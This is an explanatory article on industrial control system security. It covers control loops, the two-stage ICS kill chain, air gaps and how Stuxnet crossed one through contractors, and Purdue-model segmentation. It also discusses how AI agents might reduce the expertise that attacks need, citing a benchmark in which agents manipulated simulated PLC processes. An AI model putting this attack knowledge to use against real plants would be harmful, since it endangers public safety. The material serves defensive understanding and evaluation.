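# Air gaps, network segmentation and attacker expertise in industrial control security facing AI agents

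## How industrial control systems work and what an attack on one requires

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the computers, controllers and instruments that run a physical process such as treating water, distributing electricity or assembling cars. A fault in an ICS can cause physical harm that a fault in an office computer cannot, such as a flooded street, a wrecked turbine or unsafe drinking water. Owners long relied on isolation to keep intruders out, and on layered networks that restricted which computers could exchange messages. They also relied, mostly without saying so, on very few people knowing how to attack industrial equipment effectively.

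That scarcity of skill is now in question. In November 2026, security specialists told the trade publication CRN that powerful AI models are making specialised industrial equipment much easier to attack (Alspach, *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, 2026). They also expected defenders to gain new abilities. Assessing their claim about attackers requires understanding how control systems work and what an attack on one involves.

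### The control loop

A simple, fictional waterworks that supplies one small town can serve as an example. Raw water arrives through a pipe, a single dosing pump adds chlorine to disinfect it, and the treated water collects in a single storage tank before flowing to the town. Two operators look after the plant.

The chlorine concentration has to stay within a narrow range, and the plant adjusts it automatically. A sensor in the pipe measures the concentration and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer near the machinery. The PLC compares the reading with the set point, which is the value the operators have chosen, then calculates how fast the pump should run and sends it that command. The pump is an actuator, a part that changes something physical, as a valve, motor or circuit breaker does. As the concentration changes, the sensor measures it again and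 the PLC makes its next correction. Engineers call this cycle a control loop. The process is whatever the loop controls, which here is the water treatment.

A PLC repeats this loop for as long as it runs. On each pass, or scan, it reads its inputs, runs its program on them and sends out new commands. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents and commercial PLCs, describes this cycle. A loop can take from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the reference work of the US standards agency NIST. The repetition matters for security because if someone changes a value inside the PLC, the next scan may overwrite it.

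Bigger installations contain many such loops, and the output of one often supplies the set point of another. A refinery coordinates its loops on a single site, while a power company or pipeline operator supervises loops across a region from one control centre, an arrangement called supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA).

### Screens, workstations and safety systems

The operators of the waterworks watch the process through a human-machine interface (HMI), a screen that shows the chlorine reading, pump speed and tank level, along with alarms and past values. They can change a set point from the same screen. The PLC's program is usually rewritten from the engineering workstation, a computer that holds the programming software for the controllers. At a plant this small, an outside contractor might be the only person who uses it. An intruder who takes over the HMI can enter the wrong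 set points, while one who takes over the engineering workstation may be able to change the program that determines how the PLC responds to any set point.

Neither computer should be the last protection against an accident. Plants with serious hazards, such as refineries and chemical works, add a safety system: separate sensors, a separate controller and separate valves or switches, which bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. At the waterworks, it could be a simple circuit that cuts power to the dosing pump when the chlorine reading climbs too high. Designers historically kept safety systems physically separate from everything else, but Stouffer and colleagues note that some modern products let the safety and control systems communicate, or combine them in one device. This weakens security. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante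 and Lee, 2015) points out that an attacker has far less work to do when safety and operations share a network.

Some protections have no network connection. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) gives the example of a pipeline's pressure release valve, which works mechanically and limits the damage whatever the computers do.

### Why the plant and the office follow different rules

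The waterworks also has an office, where staff send bills and answer email. The office computers form one network, and the PLC, the HMI and the engineering workstation form another, called the control network. A device called a boundary firewall sits between the two networks, letting some traffic through and blocking the rest. Specialists call the office side information technology (IT) and the plant side operational technology (OT).

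Office IT and operational technology (OT) have different priorities. A company can manage without email for an afternoon, and restarting a troublesome office computer is routine. Operators can't casually restart the dosing controller at a water plant, because the town is still drinking the water. Stouffer and colleagues advise that OT staff must often plan outages days or weeks ahead, and they treat any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable. An example would be a login screen that locks an operator out during an emergency. *Principles of operational technology cyber security* makes "safety is paramount" its first principle, because people who run physical plant must weigh threats to life in their daily decisions.

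Availability, the property of staying in service, is often mentioned alongside safety, but the two can conflict. For example, a dosing pump that never stops is available but dangerous. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued at a 2019 conference that a process must also be controllable, and that operators must be able to stop it when they need to (reported by The CyberWire in *Process integrity as central to ICS security* (2019)).

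These priorities explain why industrial equipment is old and its software outdated. Stouffer and colleagues put the typical life of an IT component at three to five years, and that of deployed OT at 10 to 15 years "and sometimes longer". Updating the software is slow because the vendor tests each patch, the plant's owner tests it again on similar equipment, and installation waits for a planned outage. The plant may then need to revalidate the system. Some controllers run operating systems that their makers no longer support, and others lack the memory for modern security features. Dragos' *Launched*, the introduction to its 2026 annual review, reports that a quarter of the previous year's security advisories for industrial products offered neither a patch nor any other remedy. Dragos also judged that 27 percent of the vulnerabilities did not warrant fixing, so leaving a plant unpatched is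 not necessarily negligent.

The protocols these devices use to exchange messages are also old. In February 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA found that many owners still use industrial protocols that don't check who sent a message or whether it was altered in transit, although secure versions have existed for more than two decades, as MeriTalk reported. A PLC using one of these insecure protocols cannot distinguish the operators' commands from anyone else's. Because the devices last so long, the industry will be working around these protocols "for decades", according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators*, a notice from the water industry's security information service.

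### What a deliberate physical effect requires

Even if old controllers accept commands from anyone, producing a particular physical result is a separate problem from breaking in, and most of the difficulty lies there, according to Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017). In *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, they set out to resolve a disagreement over attacks on control systems, which people had called "both easy and impossible". They accepted that these systems lack built-in security, but doubted that an attacker with modest resources and public tools could manipulate a chosen process in a chosen way and stay unnoticed. They used a laboratory testbed to show how much information such an attacker would have to gather and understand beforehand.

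An attacker targeting the waterworks would first need access, meaning the ability to send messages to the PLC. That access could come through the office network and the firewall, through a contractor's remote connection, or directly over the internet if somebody has connected the controller to it. Network design can determine whether the PLC is reachable, regardless of the attacker's skill.

An attacker with access to a controller still sees only numbers without labels. Some control the dosing pump, some record yesterday's alarms, and some do nothing. To choose among them, the attacker needs an understanding of the process, which specialists call process comprehension. Part of it is general engineering found in textbooks. The rest is site knowledge: how this plant connects its equipment, how long its water stays in the tank, how its operators react to an odd reading, and whether the cut-off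 circuit exists. Cary and Cebul observe that a company making the same product in two factories may have very different control systems in each, because the floor plan, regulations and machinery differ. They see this as a natural barrier to repeating an attack elsewhere.

Attackers need to know the specific equipment they target, but those who have learned one manufacturer's equipment can reuse part of what they know. Cary and Cebul cite an estimate that ten companies held 67 percent of the world market for factory automation in 2019. In 2017, intruders at a Middle Eastern oil and gas company targeted a model of safety device that was also in use at 18,000 other locations, though they would still have had to modify their malware for each new target.

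An attacker who understands the process must then change the process itself, not just a number in memory, and make the change last. Zhou and colleagues point out that a PLC may accept a command that is irrelevant to the process, that the control program may overwrite the command, or that its effect may be too weak to sustain a physical condition. The tank also delays the effect, because water already in storage dilutes whatever flows in later. Meanwhile, the two operators may notice and intervene, and a safety system may act before they do. Cary and Cebul therefore count preventing a timely response as a basic part of any destructive attack, alongside manipulating the process.

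Attackers can do much harm without any of this. An attacker who encrypts the HMI for ransom, or erases it, may need little more than network access, and operators then can't monitor the plant even if its pumps still work. Dragos counted 3,300 industrial organisations affected by ransomware groups in 2025. Assante and Lee rank attacks by difficulty, from simple disruption at the easy end to attacks that can repeatedly manipulate the process as the attacker intended. The scarcity of expertise protects plants from the hardest attacks but has never done much to prevent the easiest.

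### The two-stage kill chain

Assante and Lee built that scale into a fuller model, the ICS Cyber Kill Chain, which most of the field still uses. In 2011, analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin had described an intrusion as a chain of steps, the Cyber Kill Chain, in which each step gives the defender a chance to stop the attack. Assante and Lee thought this chain fitted office networks but ended too early for industrial ones. Their version has two stages.

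Stage 1 resembles ordinary espionage. The attacker studies the target, prepares a way in, gains a foothold, sets up a channel for controlling it, and then explores and copies information. Much of the useful information about a plant is in engineering files and project documents on the office network, or is held by a supplier. An attacker can skip this stage if the owner has connected control equipment directly to the internet.

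In Stage 2 the attacker uses that information to develop a capability for one particular installation, tests it, and only then delivers it and carries out the attack. Assante and Lee gave several reasons to expect this to go slowly. The work must be tailored to the target, and it usually happens elsewhere, on stolen data, because only a brazen attacker would experiment on a running plant where the staff might notice. To get a reliable result, the attacker must test on similar or identical equipment, which they may have to buy, and the purchase may attract the attention of governments. Months can pass between the stages. Cary and Cebul add that an attack needs both a hacker's skill and an industrial engineer's knowledge, and they report that past attackers stayed inside their targets for as long as seven months before acting.

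Capable teams also made mistakes. In 2014, an instance of Havex, a family of spying malware, reportedly set off an emergency shutdown at an industrial plant, which exposed it. The intruders at the oil and gas company in 2017 made an error in their code, and the safety system shut the plant down with no lasting damage.

The idea that Stage 2 is slow and costly rests at least as much on engineering sense as on the record. Assante and Lee worked through two campaigns. Havex collected information from thousands of sites over at least three years with no known Stage 2, while Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges, completed both stages. One completed attack, by a very well-resourced team, is thin support for a general rule. A later attack, which caused a short blackout in Kyiv in 2016, complicates the rule. Cary and Cebul recount that the malware searched the network automatically to make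 up for what the attackers did not know about it, so incomplete understanding was enough for a brief effect. The attackers also tried to disable protective features of the grid, but failed.

More recent observations suggest that attackers are doing the preparatory work. Dragos, the company that Lee founded, writes in its 2026 review that adversaries have moved from holding access in reserve to mapping control loops. It credits one group, VOLTZITE, with Stage 2 capability because the group took configuration files and alarm data from engineering workstations and investigated what makes processes stop. Another group broke in and handed the access over, which lets each team specialise. Dragos sells industrial security and so has an interest in the threat it describes, but its account is specific about what the intruders took, and little of that material would be useful to an ordinary thief.

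Part of the money spent on Stage 2 pays for scarce people who can read a controller's program and work out what it does. The rest goes on things that skill does not supply, including the plant's own drawings, a test rig, and undetected time on the network.

### AI agents

An AI agent here means a language model that uses tools, sees the results and chooses its next step with little or no human direction. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent as a model combined with instructions, tools such as the ability to run programs, a record of what has happened so far, and ordinary software, called the runner, that connects them. On each turn the model selects one action, and the runner checks it, carries it out and returns the result. The model uses that result to select the next action, and the cycle repeats until the model declares the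 task finished or reaches a limit. While a chatbot can only answer a person's questions about PLCs and leave the work to them, an agent can send a message to a PLC, read the reply and try again if its guess was wrong. Given a connection and enough time, it can therefore acquire some site knowledge by trial and error. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, agents that started with network access to a PLC but no map of its contents sustained a harmful condition in a simulated process in 75 of 240 attempts.

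## The air gap

In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, every agent began with a network connection to its PLC. An air gap denies an attacker that connection, because the owner connects the control network to nothing else. For decades this was the standard protection for industrial equipment, and some owners still rely on it. But the air gap an owner believes in often does not exist, and people can carry things across a real one.

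### What counts as an air gap

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a control network and other networks. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) requires that the systems have no physical connection and that data pass between them "only manually, under human control". Its example is two computers on opposite sides of a room, with a person carrying a disk from one to the other. A plant whose staff bring in files on a USB stick every week therefore still has an air gap.

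The phrase "physical connection" leaves it unclear whether radio links count. In 2022 a working group of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body that sets rules for website certificates, discussed how to word its own definition. One option, which Josefowitz (2022) quotes in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, added "or wirelessly" to the older text. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* also requires that an air-gapped computer be unable to connect by wire or by radio. A plant with a forgotten radio modem is not air-gapped under either wording.

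People sometimes use the term "air gap" for several other arrangements that resemble one. One is the boundary firewall at the small waterworks, which still allows a connection, subject to rules. Stouffer and colleagues call firewalls very flexible and say they are typically the main protection for OT devices. That flexibility also means that one badly written rule can open a path nobody intended.

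The waterworks could also make the control network logically separate, running office and control traffic over the same cables and switches and relying on software settings to keep the two apart. An office computer then can't ordinarily send anything to the PLC, but the separation lasts only while the settings are right and nobody hostile controls the switches. A unidirectional gateway is more reliable because its hardware lets data leave the control network but not enter it. The manager could read the chlorine level from the office but not change it. This is not an air gap either, because data still flows out automatically.

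### What still crosses

A plant disconnected from outside networks still needs software updates from vendors, control program revisions from consultants, and replacements for broken machines. If the waterworks had no network connection, the contractor who maintains its PLC would bring in a laptop that had been connected to other people's networks the week before.

Engineers call this hand-carried traffic "sneakernet". Eric Byres, then chief technology officer of the industrial security company Tofino Security, based his case against air gaps largely on it. In *SCADA Air Gaps*, he wrote that anyone who calls a control system completely isolated is looking only at the obvious network flows and ignoring the sneakernet flows, which he considered "every bit as dangerous". He criticised the belief in isolation but did not object to separating networks as one measure among several.

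*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (2026), guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies in six other countries, gives the same example of an infected laptop plugged into a production network. It also warns buyers that equipment may arrive with hidden or undocumented devices inside, so the supplier may have built in a connection that the owner doesn't know about.

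Figures on how often this happens are scarce. *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton that, at one global manufacturing firm, 60 percent of the cyber incidents of unknown origin turned out to come from USB devices that insiders had carried in. The figure covers a single company and only the incidents that nobody had been able to explain, and it does not show how many of the devices came near a controller. It does suggest that a firm can have a steady flow of infected USB sticks without noticing that they are causing its incidents.

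### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the standard example of an attack on an isolated plant. The malware sabotaged the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, and VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, found it in 2010. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) is the fullest technical account. Langner, a control system security consultant, studied the code for three years and compared it with what he could learn about the plant. He attributes the operation to the United States and notes that the New York Times reporter David Sanger later found several high-ranking officials eager to talk about it.

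Natanz enriched uranium in thousands of gas centrifuges, tall cylinders with rotors that spin very fast. Iran used an obsolete model, the IR-1, and never got it to run reliably. It made up for this by building centrifuges faster than they broke, and by adding a protection system that could shut off a failing machine while its neighbours kept running. Langner found two attacks in the malware, both aimed at the rotors. The older one interfered with the protection system so that gas pressure rose and strained the rotors, while the control room saw recorded readings from normal operation. Someone submitted a sample of this version to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. The newer attack, which appeared in 2009, changed the speed of the rotors instead, and was much simpler and easier to notice.

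The older version of Stuxnet could not spread by itself, so someone had to install it on a computer, most likely a portable engineering machine, or pass it along on a USB stick. The newer version could copy itself within trusted networks and through USB sticks. Langner takes the change as a sign that the attackers had lost their direct route to the people who worked on the equipment, or had never had one for this part of the plant. They infected the computers of contractors, who had weaker security than Natanz and were authorized to connect laptops to its most critical systems. The contractors did not need to know they were carrying the malware. According to Langner, the industry had discussed malicious insiders for years but had entirely overlooked unwitting ones.

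Langner argues that contractors also carried Stuxnet out, on infected laptops they took to other clients, perhaps including other air-gapped sites. Those clients had contractors of their own, and remote connections between trusted networks spread the malware between continents. It eventually infected roughly 100,000 computers around the world. Langner rejects, on technical grounds, the popular story that a programming error let it escape onto the internet.

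Nobody has settled how many centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed. Most discussions start from 1,000, a figure that the Institute for Science and International Security examined in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* in December 2010. The number is hard to establish because IR-1 centrifuges often broke without sabotage. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, told the institute that failures could reach ten percent a year. Langner counts about 4,000 centrifuges in operation in the summer of 2010, so at that rate up to 400 would have failed in a year without sabotage. A loss of 1,000 would stand out, but no one can tell from a broken rotor why it broke.

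Production figures don't show whether the attack worked either. Output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when the attack should have been doing damage, and stayed up in the following months, but it remained far below what the centrifuges were designed to deliver. The institute suggested that operators may have rushed to replace broken machines in the groups that were enriching uranium, which would have hidden the losses. The rise is consistent with either a failed attack or one that kept output from rising further.

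Langner thinks people arguing over the numbers misunderstand the attackers' purpose. He believes the attackers could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once but deliberately avoided it, because they wanted to shorten the machines' lives and leave Iran's engineers baffled by their own plant. He estimates that Stuxnet set the nuclear programme back by two years, and thinks destroying every operating centrifuge at once would have set it back no further, because Iran had another 5,000 in storage. The code is good evidence of what the attackers intended but, as Langner accepts, much weaker evidence of what happened. Nobody has published how many controllers were infected, and the problems in the IAEA's 2009 reports could have had another cause. Langner's two-year figure should be treated only as an expert's estimate.

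The older attack depended on detailed knowledge of Natanz, which Langner argues the attackers could not have got from network traffic and computer files alone. Centrifuges behave differently when they are empty, so he concludes that the attackers must have tested the attack on a working copy of part of the plant, using real uranium gas. He attributes well over half of the development cost to concealment. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, and that change alone would have made the attack useless.

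Isolation had not kept all of this knowledge inside the plant. Langner had expected the design of Natanz to be top secret, but he reconstructed much of it from Iranian television footage and official photographs, some of which showed legible control room screens. An air gap restricts what reaches the controllers, but it doesn't prevent footage and photographs from revealing the plant's design.

Once inside, Stuxnet needed no further instructions. In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked traffic to the servers that the attackers had used to monitor and adjust the campaign, but the malware kept running. Langner adds that the attackers had no technical means of stopping it on controllers it had already infected.

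The air gap that people often say Stuxnet "jumped" may have been intact the whole time, because Shirey's definition allows people to carry data across by hand. The mistake was to assume that a plant with no network connection has no way in.

### Air gaps that exist only on paper

The operators of Natanz tried to isolate it, but many companies that regard their control systems as separate have connected them without fully realising it. The most quoted evidence is the testimony that Sean McGurk, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's national cybersecurity centre, gave to a House subcommittee on 25 May 2011 (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Cybersecurity*, 2011). He said his department had carried out hundreds of vulnerability assessments at private companies and "in no case" had it found the operations network separated from the business network. The assessors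 found 11 direct connections on average, and as many as 250 in extreme cases.

This is strong testimony, but it is an official's spoken summary. McGurk did not list the sites for the subcommittee or explain how his teams chose them, and companies that receive a government assessment may differ from those that don't. He also did not say how many of the companies had claimed to have an air gap, or how many of the connections ran through a well-managed firewall. The figures are 15 years old. They do show that complete separation was very rare among a large number of American companies, and that a typical company had several connections.

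Nothing since then suggests the trend has reversed. In guidance on keeping records of industrial systems, the NCSC (2025) wrote that control networks were traditionally isolated but now connect to business systems, outside vendors and cloud services. The reasons are commercial. Remote support is cheaper than a site visit, and software that predicts when a pump will fail needs data from the pump.

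Owners lose track of these connections because plants change over decades and the drawings fall out of date. The NCSC's 2025 guidance advises them to compare their documents with what monitoring tools detect on the network, and to ask long-serving staff, who may be the only people who know about an undocumented change. Its 2026 guidance adds that an unsecured radio link deep inside a control network may be part of the network's outer edge without appearing on any diagram. Capra and colleagues similarly warn that organisations may be counting on "air gaps that no longer exist".

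Wrongly believing that a plant is isolated can itself make the plant less secure. According to Automation World's *Unicorns & Air Gaps* (2013), Byres told an industry conference that vendors were using the air gap to excuse flaws in their products, and that plant managers were using it to justify weak policies, on the grounds that nothing bad could get across. His employer sold security products for connected plants, so the argument suited its business, but it is still persuasive. An owner who is sure that nobody can reach the PLC has little reason to pay for one that checks who is sending it commands.

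### The case for real isolation

Few specialists have defended the air gap in public. In *SCADA Security*, Byres described spending hours searching for a security blogger who favoured air gaps and finding none. He had earlier quoted one supporter, Paul Ferguson, but had to apologise because the quotation was years old and Ferguson had since written that physical separation was not "operationally feasible in the real world". However, searching blogs is a poor way to survey plants, because the engineers who run isolated systems have little reason to advertise them.

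Nuclear power is the usual exception. Even Byres accepted that some extremely high-risk systems may be truly air-gapped. His example was reactor controls, though he was repeating what others had told him. The exception is plausible because a reactor's owner can justify costs that would ruin a small waterworks, such as sending staff to the site for every repair. McGurk's findings don't refute it, because an average over hundreds of private companies reveals little about the few that treat isolation as a condition of operating. McGurk himself told the subcommittee that one way to deal with ageing control equipment is to enclose it in a secure environment.

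Stuxnet also supports the case for air gaps more than its reputation suggests. Because Natanz was hard to reach, the attackers had to find people who would carry the malware in, commit to a design in advance, and build a replica to test it on. When they apparently lost access through those people, they had to rework the malware to spread by itself, which made it far more conspicuous. An air gap is useful if it forces a powerful state to go to such trouble. Langner calls air gaps and similar barriers a good thing in themselves "but not sufficient", and he is scathing about people who recommended them as the remedy for Stuxnet.

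Current official advice treats isolation partly as an emergency measure to prepare in advance. The NCSC wants critical control systems to be able to run independently of all outside systems, with a disconnection plan that staff test regularly. A plant with good internal controls can cut off one compromised supplier and leave the rest connected, but a plant with few controls may have to disconnect entirely. The NCSC also warns that some data has to keep flowing because losing it could create unsafe conditions, and that a supplier who normally works remotely may have to travel to the site. A permanent air gap could therefore be more dangerous than staying connected for a plant that depends on outside data to run safely.

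### "This plant is air-gapped, so remote attackers cannot harm it"

Plant managers who rely on isolation are making an argument, though they seldom spell it out. Written in full, it needs four premises:

1. No network connection of any kind, wired or wireless, permanent or temporary, joins the control network to another network.
2. Without such a connection, nobody outside can exchange messages with the controllers.
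3. Nothing that people bring into the plant carries an attacker's software.
4. An attacker can harm the plant only through its controllers.

The claim about messages is nearly true by definition, and it is the real strength of an air gap. It holds equally against experts and beginners.

Whether any connection exists depends on the particular plant, and the manager's confidence is poor evidence that there is none. McGurk's assessors kept finding connections. The answer can also change from day to day. If the contractor at the waterworks plugs in a mobile modem on Tuesday to download a manual, the plant has no air gap that day, even if the drawings show one.

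The assumption that people don't carry malware into an air-gapped plant was wrong at Natanz, even though the site was secret and heavily guarded. Plants can reduce this risk by checking every laptop and USB stick at the door. But the older version of Stuxnet looked much like a legitimate engineering project, and antivirus companies took six years to recognise the 2007 sample as malware, so a check for known malware would have passed it.

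People are most likely to overlook the premise that harm must come through the controllers. In 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company, with ransomware. As Capra and colleagues recount, it hit the billing and invoicing systems but left the pipeline's own controls working. The company shut the pipeline down anyway, because it could no longer safely monitor or measure what was flowing through it. An air gap around the controls would not have prevented the shutdown, since the attackers never needed to reach them.

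If the plant really has no connections, a remote attacker still can't operate its controllers live, watching the effect of each command and adjusting the next. This protection is valuable, and live operation is the capability that an AI agent would add.

### What a remote AI agent changes

Very little published work deals directly with AI agents and air gaps, so what follows is mostly inferred from how each works. An agent learns about an unfamiliar PLC by trial and error, but across a real air gap it can't send messages or read replies, however capable it is. Much like Stuxnet's makers, it would have to learn about the plant from other sources and work out nearly everything beforehand. It would also still need a person to carry something across the gap, knowingly or not.

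AI could make more difference to the work attackers do before they cross the air gap. Capra and colleagues expect language models to speed up the analysis of stolen plant data and to reduce the number of experts that a sophisticated attack requires. They observe that companies have long relied on obscure firmware, niche protocols and physical isolation, and that few people have systematically examined this equipment for flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model from the AI company Anthropic, could automate such examination. Obscure firmware protects a plant only while attackers don't understand it, so easier analysis weakens that protection, but real physical isolation works just as well against attackers who understand the equipment.

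The people who cross the gap are more exposed. A contractor's office has email and an internet connection, so a remote agent can attack it like any other business. Langner described many of these contractors as very good at narrow engineering tasks and "lousy at cyber security". If agents make it easier to break into small companies, more of the laptops that arrive at isolated plants may be infected. No published case shows this happening at an air-gapped site. Even then, the malware would still have to work as intended in a plant that its makers might never have seen.

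Plants that are recorded as air-gapped but still have a connection to outside networks have the most to lose. A forgotten connection is harmless until someone finds it, and until now finding it has taken a person's time. Capra and colleagues cite researchers who used only public information to map the infrastructure that military installations depend on, taking 20 to 30 hours per site. An agent that could do similar work cheaply for thousands of sites would find more of these connections. Owners can look for them too, with the advantage that they can monitor the network from the inside.

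## Network segmentation and the Purdue model

Few plants can work without any outside connections, so most owners segment their networks, dividing them into parts and restricting the traffic between them. Unlike an air gap, segmentation lets some outside messages through, so its security depends on which messages pass and who can send them. The Purdue model is the usual guide to where the divisions should go. It describes an industrial enterprise in layers, from physical equipment at level 0 to business systems at the top. The engineers who devised it wanted to connect plants to offices and gave little thought to attackers.

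### A model for connecting the plant to the office

Theodore Williams, an engineer at Purdue University, led the work. In *The Purdue Enterprise Reference Architecture and Methodology (PERA)*, he dates the original reference model to 1986 and the start of formal work on a broader architecture to 1989. The reference model came out as a book, *A Reference model for computer integrated manufacturing (CIM)* (Williams, 1989). Twelve industrial firms supported the work on the architecture from 1989 to 1994, according to Control Engineering's *Human element gains importance in enterprise integration*. The levels that security specialists draw today are a small part of that architecture, which covered the whole life of an enterprise, from the first idea to the disposal of its assets, and included a method for deciding which tasks to leave to people.

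The Purdue model's original purpose was integration, almost the opposite of separation. Its opening chapter, the CIM Reference Model Committee's *Why a CIM Reference Model?*, gives the main goal as cheaper operation or higher output, which the committee hoped to achieve by connecting information and control systems throughout a plant. The committee wanted to avoid "islands of automation" and to give any employee with a need to know live data at workstations all over the site. The chapter mentions security only briefly, as a condition that the shared databases and networks should meet.

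*The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures*, an article from the security training organisation SANS, also says that the architecture was "never intended to be a cybersecurity reference model", and that its designers wanted to manage the segmentation between business and industrial networks. The committee's chapter gives little support to the second claim, since it is about joining those networks.

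Williams had practical reasons for using levels. According to *Excerpt #2*, a book extract by Mustard, a former president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), levels break a large problem into smaller ones, limit who is responsible for what, and separate tasks by planning horizon and required response time. For example, a dosing controller has to respond within seconds, while the person who orders the chlorine can plan months ahead.

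The Purdue levels entered security standards through the ISA's committees. One committee used the Purdue reference model as the starting point for ISA-95, a standard for exchanging data between business and control systems. In 2002 the ISA set up another committee, ISA-99, to write security standards, and this committee adopted the same hierarchy. It later worked with the International Electrotechnical Commission, and the series became IEC 62443. Along the way, a hierarchy that showed which system makes which decisions also came to show which computers may exchange messages. Mustard complains that most automation engineers know the hierarchy only from these standards and have a limited grasp of the principles behind it.

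### The levels at the waterworks

The small waterworks fits the model easily, apart from the top level.

| Level | What it contains | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Corporate services shared by many sites | Nothing, unless a regional company buys the plant |
| 4 | The local business network | Billing, email and the manager's computer |
| 3 | Systems that support or supervise the whole site | The engineering workstation and a database of past readings |
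| 2 | Supervision of a single process | The HMI |
| 1 | Controllers | The PLC |
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | The chlorine sensor and the dosing pump |

Real plants don't always match the model. SANS notes that modern products often combine levels 0 and 1, and its own reference design puts some operator screens at level 3. It also points out that equipment lower in the hierarchy generally has more power over the process and fewer protections of its own. The manager's computer has a login, antivirus software and regular updates, but can do little to the water. The PLC controls the chlorine and may accept commands from anyone who can send it a message, so it depends on the network and the levels above to keep strangers away.

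Each level of the hierarchy should also be able to keep working when the one above it fails, a principle Mustard considers central to the model. If the HMI breaks down, the PLC continues dosing, and if the office network goes offline, the whole plant keeps running. If the PLC fails, the plant must either run safely without it or shut down. The rule began in engineering, but it also determines whether an owner can disconnect the office network during an attack without stopping the plant. Colonial Pipeline broke this rule in 2021, when ransomware in its business systems was enough to stop fuel deliveries.

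### Buffer networks, zones and conduits

The original Purdue model has no barrier between levels 3 and 4. As demand for plant data grew, owners added a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a small buffer network between the control network and the office network. Computers on either side can exchange messages with machines in the DMZ, but firewalls stop them from connecting to each other directly.

The database at level 3 sends a copy of its records to a second database in the DMZ, where the manager of the waterworks can look up last week's chlorine readings. The NCSC recommends making that transfer one-way, so that no office computer can open a connection into the control network. The contractor who maintains the PLC remotely connects to a relay computer in the DMZ, which checks the contractor's identity, passes the session on to the control network and keeps a record of it. The NCSC advises owners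 to build one well-protected route for all their suppliers, rather than one for each, and to switch access on only when someone needs it.

Stouffer and colleagues recommend firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels. Under those rules, a level 4 office computer can't send anything directly to a PLC at level 1. SANS adds a boundary between levels 2 and 3, because attacks can also start at the lowest levels. If the waterworks had an unstaffed pumping station secured by a padlock, a burglar could break in and plug a laptop into its network. The extra boundary would protect the main site from an attack launched there.

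Levels classify equipment by function, which doesn't always indicate how much protection it needs. A second PLC that ran the waterworks' lawn sprinklers would belong at level 1 alongside the one that doses the chlorine. IEC 62443 deals with this by grouping assets with the same security needs into zones and connecting the zones through controlled channels called conduits. The dosing PLC and its HMI might form one zone, the sprinkler controller another, and the circuit that cuts power to the dosing pump a third. The contractor's laptop would get its own zone because it doesn't stay on site.

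The sprinklers do not need to communicate with the dosing zone, so the owner draws no conduit between the two, and a firewall can block all traffic between them. The owner then assesses the risk to each zone and conduit in detail and gives it a target security level, based on how capable an attacker it should withstand.

Owners can divide the network further within a zone. The NCSC describes micro-segmentation, in which a sensor may communicate with its own controller but with nothing else in the zone. Some firewalls can also inspect the content of messages, allowing those that read a value and blocking those that would change one.

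### Assumptions behind a segmented network

A drawing of levels and zones records what the owner intended. It describes what an attacker would actually face only if several assumptions hold:

- All traffic uses the channels on the drawing.
- The devices at each boundary enforce the rules as drawn.
- An intruder has to work down from the office level by level, slowly enough for someone to notice.
- Devices inside a zone can safely trust one another.
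- Anyone who logs in with valid credentials is a legitimate user.

Connections missing from the network diagram are common, as McGurk's assessors found. The NCSC describes how they accumulate as an organisation connects billing platforms, business systems and maintenance companies, often with a special arrangement for each. A firewall can filter only the traffic that passes through it, so if a supplier fits a mobile modem to a pump, the waterworks' firewall won't filter the modem's traffic, even if every rule is correct.

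Boundaries can also stop matching the network diagram, for example when an engineer opens a path for a repair and forgets to close it. Stouffer and colleagues note that sites differ considerably in how they handle traffic leaving the control network, and they advise owners to restrict it as tightly as incoming traffic. Outgoing connections matter because an intruder's software can use them to contact the intruder. A unidirectional gateway avoids some of these errors, since nobody can reverse its direction by changing a setting. But the NCSC warns against installing two of them, one in each direction, and leaving software on the trusted side to process whatever comes in. That arrangement restores a two-way connection while looking like hardware protection.

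The idea of a slow descent combines two kinds of protection. One is rules that block messages, whatever the sender's expertise. The other is delay, which comes largely from the hours an intruder spends exploring an unfamiliar network, finding passwords and learning what each machine does. An AI agent could do much of that work at low cost, so an owner who expects weeks to pass between a break-in at the office and the first interference with the HMI is partly relying on the attacker's labour costs. The descent may also be short. SANS observes that most attackers first enter the control network at level 3, where the most sensitive data and points of control are usually found.

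Trust inside a zone comes partly from old equipment. Stouffer and colleagues point out that firewalls between zones don't stop an intruder from moving around within one. Users past the perimeter often get broad access. The NCSC gives the example of a contractor who connects remotely to service one machine on an undivided, or "flat", network and can then reach every other device on it.

Credentials are an especially weak test of identity in a control room because, as Stouffer and colleagues note, OT staff may share them. Two operators at the waterworks might reasonably use the same HMI password so that either can act in an emergency, but then the HMI can't distinguish them from each other or from someone who has stolen the password.

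### Ukraine, 2015: the operators' own controls

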